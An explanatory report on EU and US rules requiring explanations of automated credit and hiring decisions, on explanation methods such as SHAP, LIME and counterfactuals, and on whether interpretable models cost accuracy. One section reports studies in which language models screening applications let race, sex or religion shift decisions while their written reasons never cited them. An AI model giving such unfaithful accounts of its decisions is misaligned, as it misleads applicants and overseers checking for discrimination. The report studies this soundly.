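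Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and the human oversight measures. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly oblige the provider to build such features. This is a weakness, because an employer that buys a CV-ranking program can explain a ranking only as well as the program and its instructions allow. A rejected candidate has no claim against the provider under Article 13.

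The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is easier to use. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, though not mortgages, and it too applies to partly automated assessments. Under Article 18, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask for a review. In the loan example, the bank would have to tell the woman how the 29% affected the refusal, even if an employee had made the final decision. Lenders that buy scores from an agency will need enough information from it to answer such questions.

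| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation using the data | The person whose data it uses | That it makes automated decisions, the logic involved and the likely consequences | Unprompted, when it collects the data or normally within a month of obtaining them elsewhere; since 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation that took the decision, which can be a credit agency | The affected person | The procedure and principles it actually applied to their data | On request, normally within a month; since 25 May 2018 |
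| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The consumer | The assessment, including the logic and risks of automated processing and its effect on the decision | On request; from 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | How to interpret and use the system, and its accuracy, limits and risks | With the system; from 2 December 2027 for new Annex III systems |
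| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request; formally since 2 August 2026, but probably not usable before 2 December 2027 |

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days, which either gives the specific principal reasons or tells applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. But the lender may write "length of residence" without saying it was too short, so applicants learn which factors counted against them but not what would have changed the result. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate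 reasons. The regulator can withdraw this guidance, but only Congress can repeal the duty to give reasons, because it is in the statute.

### The Bulgarian references

The Sofia District Court has twice asked the Court of Justice to interpret Article 86. In one case, C-806/24, the phone company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer argued that Yettel's automated fee calculation fell under the article. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, seven of which cite the AI Act. The Sofia court asked whether consumers can find out which algorithm and parameters produced an invoice, whether a court can demand the source code, and whether a judge must be able to review the automated result. Most of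 the other questions concern consumer law, such as limits on early termination fees.

The customer's argument under Article 86 looks weak. Annex III does not list billing software, and a program that only multiplies usage by a fixed tariff is probably not an AI system. The question about legal costs is more promising because it does not depend on Article 86. The Sofia court asks whether a consumer must pay part of the costs if the company explained its algorithm only after suing.

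In Case C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers, a court expert used software to help prepare a report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes what appears to be the same case and says that the software simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the Sofia court's ten questions, which include whether such software is high-risk, whether an expert satisfies Article 86 by checking the result against professional experience, and whether the expert must account for every calculation. The court also asks whether it may refer questions about rules that do not yet apply.

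EU Law Radar comments that requiring a full account of the algorithm would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while requiring none would limit explanations to whatever the software licence permits. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests a compromise in which the expert explains the main assumptions in plain language and the judge examines any confidential details separately. But the court may never decide this question, because Annex III covers software that assists judges and does not mention court experts.

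In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. Both were still pending then, and the Court does not appear to have decided either since.

### Explanation and justification

An accurate account of how a model reached its result does not show that the reasons were good. If a bank tells an applicant that her score fell because she applied at two in the morning, she knows what lowered her score, but not why the bank thinks that is a fair reason to lower it. Selbst and Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people also need to know why a model has the rules it does, which depends on choices its developers made and should have documented. SmarterArticles describes more recent work by three researchers in Germany, who found that people cannot use the most popular explanation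 methods to tell whether a decision about them was wrong.

The loan example shows the gap. The bank justifies its threshold by what it earns on good loans and loses on failed ones, but those figures are not in the model. The woman could reasonably ask whether the bank loses as much as it assumes, since a smaller loss would have meant a higher threshold and perhaps a loan for her.

The German rulings make a similar distinction. Pfitzer reports that the Federal Court of Justice found no right under the GDPR to an explanation of how scientifically reliable a scoring model is. A customer can use the right to an explanation to find out how SCHUFA weighted their credit history, but not whether that weighting is predictive. A German provision on scoring that took effect on 20 November 2026 may change what agencies must disclose.

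But requiring only a justification would be worse, because an organisation could choose respectable reasons that played no part in the decision. In CK's case, the company's account of "equal weighting" sounded fair but did not match what it had done or explain the refusal. In the Dutch childcare scandal, an official could have justified investigating a family by pointing to a missing signature, but only an account of the model would have revealed that the family's lack of Dutch citizenship had raised its score.

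People who contest a decision therefore need both, and EU law mostly gives them the causal account first. Under the GDPR, the organisation must be able to show a data protection authority or court that its use of the data was lawful and fair. In a discrimination case, once the facts suggest unequal treatment, the employer or lender has to prove that it did not discriminate. The woman at the bank can find out what counted against her by asking, but she may have to bring a complaint to make the bank defend its reasons.

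## How are explanations of a model computed, and are they faithful to it?

A bank explains a decision by a complex model, such as a neural network, by running a separate program that probes the finished model and produces a *post-hoc explanation*. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation reflects what the model did. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation, incomplete ones that leave out a factor that influenced the result and unsound ones that cite a factor that had no influence.

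Common explanation methods are exact for very simple models, but for complex models they often give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Language models that screen applications can write explanations of their own answers, but these sometimes omit factors that changed the answer.

### One refusal explained in two ways

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this invented formula and lends to anyone with at least 400 points:

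score = 300 + 5 × income in thousands of euros − 60 × missed payments + 10 × years at the current address

One applicant earns €26,000, has one missed payment and has lived at his address for two years. He scores 390, so the bank refuses him. The average applicant earns €32,000, has 0.5 missed payments, has lived at the same address for six years and scores 490.

A *feature attribution* assigns each input a positive or negative share of the score. Here it divides up the 100-point gap between this applicant's score and the average applicant's. Because the formula is a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so income accounts for 5 × (26 − 32) = −30 points. The last column of the table gives the counterfactual explanations.

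| Input | His value | Average | Attribution | Change that would have got him the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €26,000 | €32,000 | −30 | €2,000 more |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −30 | None on record |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | −40 | One more year |

The three attributions explain why he scored below the average applicant, but they don't show what he most needs to know, which is that he was 10 points short of a loan. Deleting the missed payment would add 60 points and take him to 450, but its attribution of −30 could lead him to expect only 30. The attribution is smaller because it compares him with the average applicant, who has half a missed payment.

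He can act on the counterfactuals by waiting a year or looking for slightly better pay, and he can use them to contest the decision if the missed payment is an error. The attributions are more useful for challenging the bank's criteria. When he sees that his address counted against him more than anything else, he might ask why the bank penalises people who have recently moved.

### Shapley values and SHAP

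Dividing the points becomes harder when inputs interact. Suppose the bank also deducts 40 points from anyone who earns less than €30,000 and has at least one missed payment. The applicant's score falls to 350, and it is unclear whether to attribute the extra 40-point deduction to his income or his missed payment.

One way to measure each input's effect is to start with the average applicant and switch the inputs to this applicant's values one at a time. If income changes first, it lowers the score by 30 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 70 because it triggers the deduction. If the missed payment changes first, it lowers the score by 30 and income then lowers it by 70. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for games with several players, is an input's average effect over all possible orders. Income and the missed payment each get −50 and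 the address still gets −40, which together account for the 140-point difference between 490 and 350.

For a model with *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *j*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. The second bracket is the change in the output when *j* is added to *S*.

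SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this formula to machine learning models. To calculate *v*(*S*), the software keeps the applicant's values for the inputs in *S*, takes the rest from a background set of other people, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. The sum of the attributions and the model's average output always equals the applicant's score.

The number of sets of inputs doubles with every extra input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. For tree models, the software can use the structure of the trees as a shortcut. For other models, it usually tests only a sample of the sets. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) warns that such approximations can make the result less faithful.

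Lenders use these methods widely. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), it is close to standard practice in credit risk to pick the model that predicts best and then explain it with SHAP or an older method, LIME.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, replaces the complex model with a simple one that is meant to hold only near the applicant:

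1. The software creates many artificial applicants by randomly varying the real applicant's inputs.
2. It runs the complex model on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to those who resemble the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple linear model, called a *local surrogate*, to the weighted results.
5. It reports the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

This basic form of LIME would return the weights of the bank's original formula, which are 5, −60 and 10. They are the same for every applicant and measure how fast the score changes with each input, not how much each input contributed to this applicant's result.

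With the extra deduction, the explanation depends on how widely the software spreads the artificial applicants. If they all earn within €3,000 of the real one, none reaches €30,000 and the surrogate misses the effect of crossing that threshold. If they range more widely, the surrogate fits a gradual slope to the sudden jump and overstates the effect of a small pay rise.

### Counterfactual search

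Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Given an applicant *x*, a model *f* and a threshold *t*, the software looks for an alternative applicant *x′* who is as close as possible to *x* but gets the loan:

minimise *distance*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ *t*

Someone has to choose how to measure distance, because €2,000 and one year have no common unit. One common approach divides each change by how much the input typically varies between people. Suppose the typical variation is €10,000 for income, one for missed payments and four years for time at an address. The €2,000 raise then has a distance of 0.2, the extra year 0.25 and the deleted missed payment 1. A search that returns only the closest change would give the applicant the raise and omit the missed payment.

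Changes can also be combined in many ways, such as €1,000 more income and six more months at the address. Software such as DiCE can therefore return several counterfactuals. In a complex model, the software finds them by trial and error from random starting points, so two runs can produce different advice for the same person. A bank could reasonably show one counterfactual for each input the applicant can change or check, as in the table above, but the method does not require this.

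### Where the methods break down

Correlated inputs are a problem for all three methods. Suppose every applicant opened an account with the bank when they moved to their current address, so years at the address always equal years as a customer. The bank could award 10 points for each year at the address, or 5 points for each year at the address and 5 for each year as a customer. Both formulas would give everyone the same score. But the attribution for years at the address would be −40 with the first formula and −20 with the second, which would attribute the other −20 to years as a customer.

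Splitting the formula also changes the counterfactual. A search that varies one input at a time would find that the applicant needs two more years at his address, but he would actually need only one, because his years as a customer would rise as well.

SHAP and LIME also test the model on people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 25 years. The developer never trained the model on such cases, so the model's output for them can be arbitrary. A dishonest developer can exploit this to hide discrimination from the explanation.

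SHAP attributions also depend on the background group, or *baseline*, so they mean little unless the bank says which group it used. Suppose the bank compares the applicant only with people under 30, who on average earn €24,000, have 0.5 missed payments, have lived at their address for two years and score 410. The attributions are now +10 for income, −30 for the missed payment and 0 for the address. His income now counts in his favour instead of against him, and his address no longer counts at all, although his score and the refusal are unchanged.

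Explanations can also be unstable, meaning they differ greatly between similar people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses heart disease records to train a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and compares one patient with the 50 most similar ones. Even among patients of nearly the same age, the SHAP value for age was positive for some and negative for others.

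In another of their models, the SHAP values for age rose steadily from younger to older patients, so a doctor would conclude that the predicted risk rises with age. But when they raised only the age of one patient, the predicted risk fell. This can happen because changing one input can also change the SHAP values of the others. An additive model, such as the bank's original formula, rules this out because each input has its own separate effect. Powerful models are rarely additive, so the applicant's SHAP values of −30, −30 and −40 are an example of the method under the best conditions.

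### The disagreement problem

Different methods rank the inputs differently even for the bank's simple formula. SHAP puts the address first, with −40. LIME puts missed payments first, with −60. Gradient × Input multiplies each weight by the applicant's value, which gives 130, −60 and 20 and puts income first. Income also changes sign, from −30 under SHAP to +5 under LIME. None of these numbers is wrong, because each method measures something different, but an applicant or loan officer who sees only a bar chart labelled "importance" could not know that.

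*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often explanation methods disagree. It applied LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods to the same predictions. Gradient methods track how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. The datasets included seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants rated by COMPAS, an American risk-scoring program, and 20 facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants.

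For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several people, meaning they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because there were more inputs to disagree about. Disagreement was usually at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

Some of this disagreement comes from the definitions, as in the worked example. Methods that measure similar things, such as the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it, agreed closely. The study therefore does not show that most of the explanations were false. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, 86% of the responses showed that the person either used an arbitrary rule to resolve them, such as preferring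 a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

If SHAP attributes an unfavourable decision mainly to a person's address and LIME attributes it mainly to missed payments, a bank can send whichever explanation seems more acceptable and truthfully say that it used a recognised method. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to the person's data. A chart that states neither what it measures nor the comparison group barely meets that standard.

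*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would remove the disagreement, but the explanations could still be misleading. A bank could also avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, which needs no post-hoc explanation.

### Ratings against the AI Act

In an April 2026 study, Sovrano and colleagues examined which methods best suit the AI Act's duties to explain. A legal expert first translated the relevant articles into technical properties. For Article 86, an explanation should include all the inputs that mattered and no others, stay stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. It should also resist manipulation, but this property was given half weight. The researchers then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

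SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80, ahead of Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, at 0.68. RuleSHAP, which combines rules with SHAP values, scored 0.67. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE and 0.40 for LIME, the lowest score among the methods that can explain individual decisions. LIME received the minimum rating for stability because the artificial cases it generates at random can make its results vary between runs. SHAP also scored highest for the articles on instructions for deployers and on technical documentation.

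Sovrano and colleagues produced these scores by asking ChatGPT for first estimates based on the literature and then revising every one. They did not run the methods on any model, so the scores are weaker evidence than their decimal places make them look. They say that the scores make sense only for comparing these ten methods and do not prove legal compliance.

Some ratings also need qualification. SHAP got 4 out of 5 for stability, but the heart disease example shows that it can be very unstable when the model is. The properties also do not include whether the applicant can act on the explanation or use it to find an error. In the worked example, SHAP would score well even though its explanation leaves out that the applicant was 10 points short.

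### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues want whoever supplies an explanation to state what people can and cannot conclude from it. Their work, first published in June 2026, does not try to identify the best method. An *Explanation Card* presents the usual output and the results of extra checks in plain language.

People make assumptions when they receive a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Suppose a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account that she would need $14,000 to be approved. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people similar advice. With a complex model, any of these assumptions can be false, and she has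 no way to tell.

The same thing can happen with the simple formula. Suppose the refused applicant follows the advice to earn €2,000 more by taking a job in another city. His years at the address drop to zero, so he scores 380 and the bank refuses him again. After the move, he would need to earn €32,000 to be approved. He would learn from a card that the advice holds only if he stays at his current address.

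Günther and colleagues built a sample card from a decision tree trained on Deutschmark-era German credit data. It advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 DM. According to the card, this advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. A second card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree but warns that the advice no longer holds if the person goes on to a higher degree. Few people would guess this, and the warning also alerts the developer to a strange rule in the model.

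They also prove that a counterfactual with no surrounding region in which it stays valid carries no information about how a complex model behaves elsewhere. The model could give any output for an amount one cent above or below the suggested one. A counterfactual whose card guarantees such a region does carry information, though the region may be too small to be useful.

The card for SHAP is aimed at professionals. Its example, for a doctor, plots the SHAP values of similar patients and adds two lines that show how much the prediction actually changes when one input changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the SHAP plot as the effect of that input.

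Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could use the cards to help meet Article 13 of the AI Act, and that deployers could build their Article 86 explanations from them. The idea fits both articles because it makes the organisations that can examine the model responsible for interpreting it. But they have not yet tested whether people understand the cards or draw fewer wrong conclusions. The loan card relies on a single decision tree, whose stable regions are easy to read off. Finding such regions in a large neural network would be much harder. The provider writes the card, so the applicant must still trust that the provider ran the checks honestly.

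### When a language model gives its own reasons

An employer can also give CVs to a language model and ask it to choose candidates and explain its choices. The explanations read well, but the model generates them as text, and they may not match what drove the decision. Researchers can test this by changing one detail in an application. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the working definition that a faithful explanation should mention the change if it flipped the decision.

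*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real CVs from the IT sector, changing the names to suggest a different race or sex and telling the models not to discriminate. In simple tests, the models treated the versions almost equally. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates.

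Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' written reasoning and found no case that included race or sex as a factor. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For 63 CVs, its decision had changed when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its reasoning never included either as a factor.

That experiment looked only for race and sex. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other hidden factors in seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model suggested details that might affect the decision and, for each detail, wrote two versions of each application, one with it and one without. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain,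 but the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

All seven models tested showed hidden effects, mostly of two to six percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts too high in one and acceptable in the other. Some models favoured loan applicants with better English or a more formal style, also without citing this as a reason. In the main experiments, every hidden effect of sex favoured women.

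Because of the 30% limit, the study could report only factors that the models rarely cited. It therefore shows that hidden factors exist, but not that most factors are hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant. The researchers counted these denials as mentions, so a model could be classed as open about a factor even if it denied the factor's influence.

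*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single flipped decision proves little. This is a fair criticism of tests that rely on individual cases, and some of the 63 CVs may have flipped by chance. But chance does not explain the overall results, because random flips should go in both directions about equally often.

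The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an outsider predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit. Five other models then predicted each model's answers about similar people, with and without seeing its explanation, in 7,000 pairs of cases.

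The result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. If the outsider is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models achieved between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to their own decision process. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five outsiders guessed wrong. In some model families, larger models gave more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

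These results are compatible with the hidden biases. A factor that shifts approvals by 3.7 points changes only a small share of decisions, so an outsider unaware of it will still predict most cases correctly. An explanation can therefore describe the main reasons well and omit an illegal one, which makes average helpfulness the wrong measure for someone who suspects discrimination.

Counterfactuals that language models write about their own decisions are less reliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make judgments, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, and then to change the details so that the answer would flip. They fed the changed details back to each model to check whether its answer flipped.

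On the income question, the proposed changes worked 97% of the time on average, but they were usually much larger than necessary. For house prices, OpenAI's o3 often proposed the largest possible house with the most rooms. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income question fell to 36%. This is like telling the refused loan applicant that an income of €100,000 would get him the loan, which is true but useless, or that €500 more would be enough, which is false. A search program avoids the false answer because it tests each change on the model before reporting it.

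A small study points the same way, though it used quiz questions instead of applications. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose between possible answers and say what information was missing about one they rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were about information that was already there. In one of three set-ups, the models switched to the rejected answer more often when Rastogi added information that really was missing than when he added something irrelevant. The other two set-ups showed no clear increase.

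Few loan officers or applicants can read a list of SHAP values. Banks can use a language model to put these values into words, which is safer than having it produce the explanation itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) concludes that the formal attributions should remain the primary source. Someone must still check that the text matches the SHAP values, which keep all the weaknesses of the method.

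SHAP assigns points to a fixed list of inputs, so an employer cannot easily use it on a language model that reads whole CVs, which have no such list. The employer would do better to run altered copies of the CVs through the model and record which changes affect the result than to rely on the reasons the model gives.

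## Does requiring explanations make models less accurate?

A duty to explain decisions does not in itself make a model less accurate. A bank can keep its most accurate model and compute explanations afterwards with a method such as SHAP. It risks losing accuracy only if it switches to an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. The possible loss is the difference in accuracy between the best model of any kind and the best interpretable one, on the same data and by the same measure. This difference is usually small for credit and health records if the interpretable model is a modern one, but it is large for images, speech and free text.

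Most of the studies below measure accuracy by the *AUC*. For a lending model, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Models that a person can follow

A *scorecard* adds up a few whole-number points to make a prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a scorecard, learned from data by a program, that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It gives one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for five or more, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for people aged 40 or over. The predicted risk for a total of *s* points is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − 1))). A 22-year-old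 with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, has two points and a predicted risk of 73%.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. In Rudin's example, an algorithm called CORELS learned a rule list from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules are the whole model, and anyone who reads them can see that the first one uses sex.

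CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Testing every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical bounds to discard most of them without testing them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

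An *additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(missed payments) + *f*₃(years at address)

Logistic regression is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. An *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) builds each curve from the data through many small corrections, one input at a time. It can also add a table for two inputs that interact, such as a low income combined with a missed payment. A curve might show that risk falls steeply until income reaches €30,000 and hardly at all after that, a pattern that a straight line cannot show. The bank can see how many points each input gave an applicant, so it needs no separate explanation method. But few loan officers would study 300 curves, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that additive models are easy to interpret only if they are simple enough.

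### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the affected person cannot tell whether theirs is correct.

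Opaque models also make it hard to take account of facts outside the database. COMPAS, the American risk-scoring program, does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge who doesn't know this cannot sensibly adjust the score. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, which staff enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of the inputs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

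Rudin claims that readable models can be more accurate. Rudin's team tried to predict failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Seeing how the readable models worked, however, helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these significantly improved the predictions. A benchmark cannot capture this effect because all entrants must use the same data.

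Rudin had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice and finance without finding one that needed an opaque model. That is one researcher's experience, but there is also a mathematical argument for why it might hold more widely.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often describe the same data almost equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the *Rashomon set* as all the models that perform about as well as the best one. If the best model misclassifies 25% of loans and the bank accepts an error rate up to one percentage point higher, the set contains every model with an error of 26% or less. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to the set.

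Semenova and colleagues show that noisy data lead to larger ratios. Loan data are noisy because two people with identical files can have different luck, and the one who loses their job may default. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Complex models then learn accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases.
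3. Analysts notice this in testing and restrict themselves to simpler models.
4. Among these simpler models, a larger share perform about as well as the best.

A large set is also likely to contain even simpler models. If a complicated curve predicts well, so do the curves very close to it, and one of them is probably smoother.

This makes a simple, accurate model likely but not certain. The argument fails if simple models cannot come close to the complex one's accuracy, for instance because the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs. It also doesn't include a method for finding the simple model. And two models in the set can have the same error rate but refuse different applicants, so a bank cannot justify a particular refusal just by saying its model is accurate.

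### Results on credit, health and recidivism

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets. They included EBMs, boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and *tabular foundation models*. These are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, so they can make predictions from a new table without further training.

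The table gives AUCs for logistic regression and EBMs with default settings. The last column shows the best score that any single kind of model reached, with or without tuning.

| Data | Records | Logistic regression | EBM | Best of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US home-equity credit lines | about 10,500 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Consumer credit (Give Me Some Credit) | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.867 |
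| German loans | 1,000 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.796 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 768 | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Hospital readmission of diabetes patients | about 70,000 | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.672 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | about 12,700 | 0.735 | 0.802 | 0.852 |

On the four credit datasets, the EBM was at most 0.006 behind the best model. For the German loans and the diabetes diagnoses, the gap was much smaller than the variation between test runs. Logistic regression did clearly worse on the larger credit datasets and was 0.043 behind on the Taiwanese credit card data. Much of the accuracy that seems to be lost to interpretability is therefore lost by using linear models. Rudin thinks Breiman wrongly concluded that accuracy requires complexity because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and the decision trees that 1980s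 computers could build.

The last two rows show that explainable models can also be less accurate on tabular data. In the coupon data, the outcome probably depends on combinations of inputs, such as the type of coupon, the time of day and who else is in the car. Across all 51 datasets, the benchmark's ratings imply that the top model would beat even a tuned EBM about five times in six. The scores also come from averaging eight fitted copies of each EBM, so a bank that wanted a single set of curves might lose a little more accuracy.

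*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven types of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and similarly found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data.

Building an interpretable model may take the bank more effort, even if it loses no accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so a bank has to try several. The methods that search for the smallest possible model also took significantly longer to train.

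Rudin reports that the CORELS rule list, which is only a few lines long, predicts recidivism in Broward County with false positive and false negative rates similar to those of COMPAS, an expensive secret score. This does not rule out a more accurate opaque model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it on data. But Rudin also cites studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted many types of reoffending about equally well. COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it, so it may be opaque only because it is secret.

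### Wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants

It is hard to tell from an AUC gap of 0.05 alone how many people it affects. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to work this out. It compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 came first, ahead of CatBoost, the best of the boosted trees.

For each method, they report the share of defaulters it catches and its *balanced accuracy*, the average of that share and the share of good payers it accepts. TabPFN-3 catches 67.46% of defaulters and has a balanced accuracy of 69.20%, so it accepts 2 × 69.20 − 67.46 = 70.94% of good payers. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants would default. The model would then wrongly refuse 29.06% of the 8,000 good payers, or about 2,325 people, and wrongly accept 32.54% of the 2,000 defaulters, or about 651.

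| Model | AUC | Wrongly refused | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 2,936 | 703 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 2,440 | 690 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 2,325 | 651 |

A bank that used logistic regression instead of TabPFN-3 would wrongly refuse 611 more people and make 52 more bad loans. Baesens and colleagues did not test an EBM or any other modern additive model. But in TabArena, the EBM scored within 0.005 of CatBoost on all four credit datasets, so CatBoost's row is a reasonable guess at how an EBM would perform. If that guess is right, choosing an EBM over TabPFN-3 would lead to about 150 more wrong decisions per 10,000.

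These numbers depend on the threshold. The researchers chose one that balances catching defaulters against false alarms, while a bank would choose one based on its profits and losses. Lenders also know only whether the applicants they accepted repaid, so the data may not represent all applicants.

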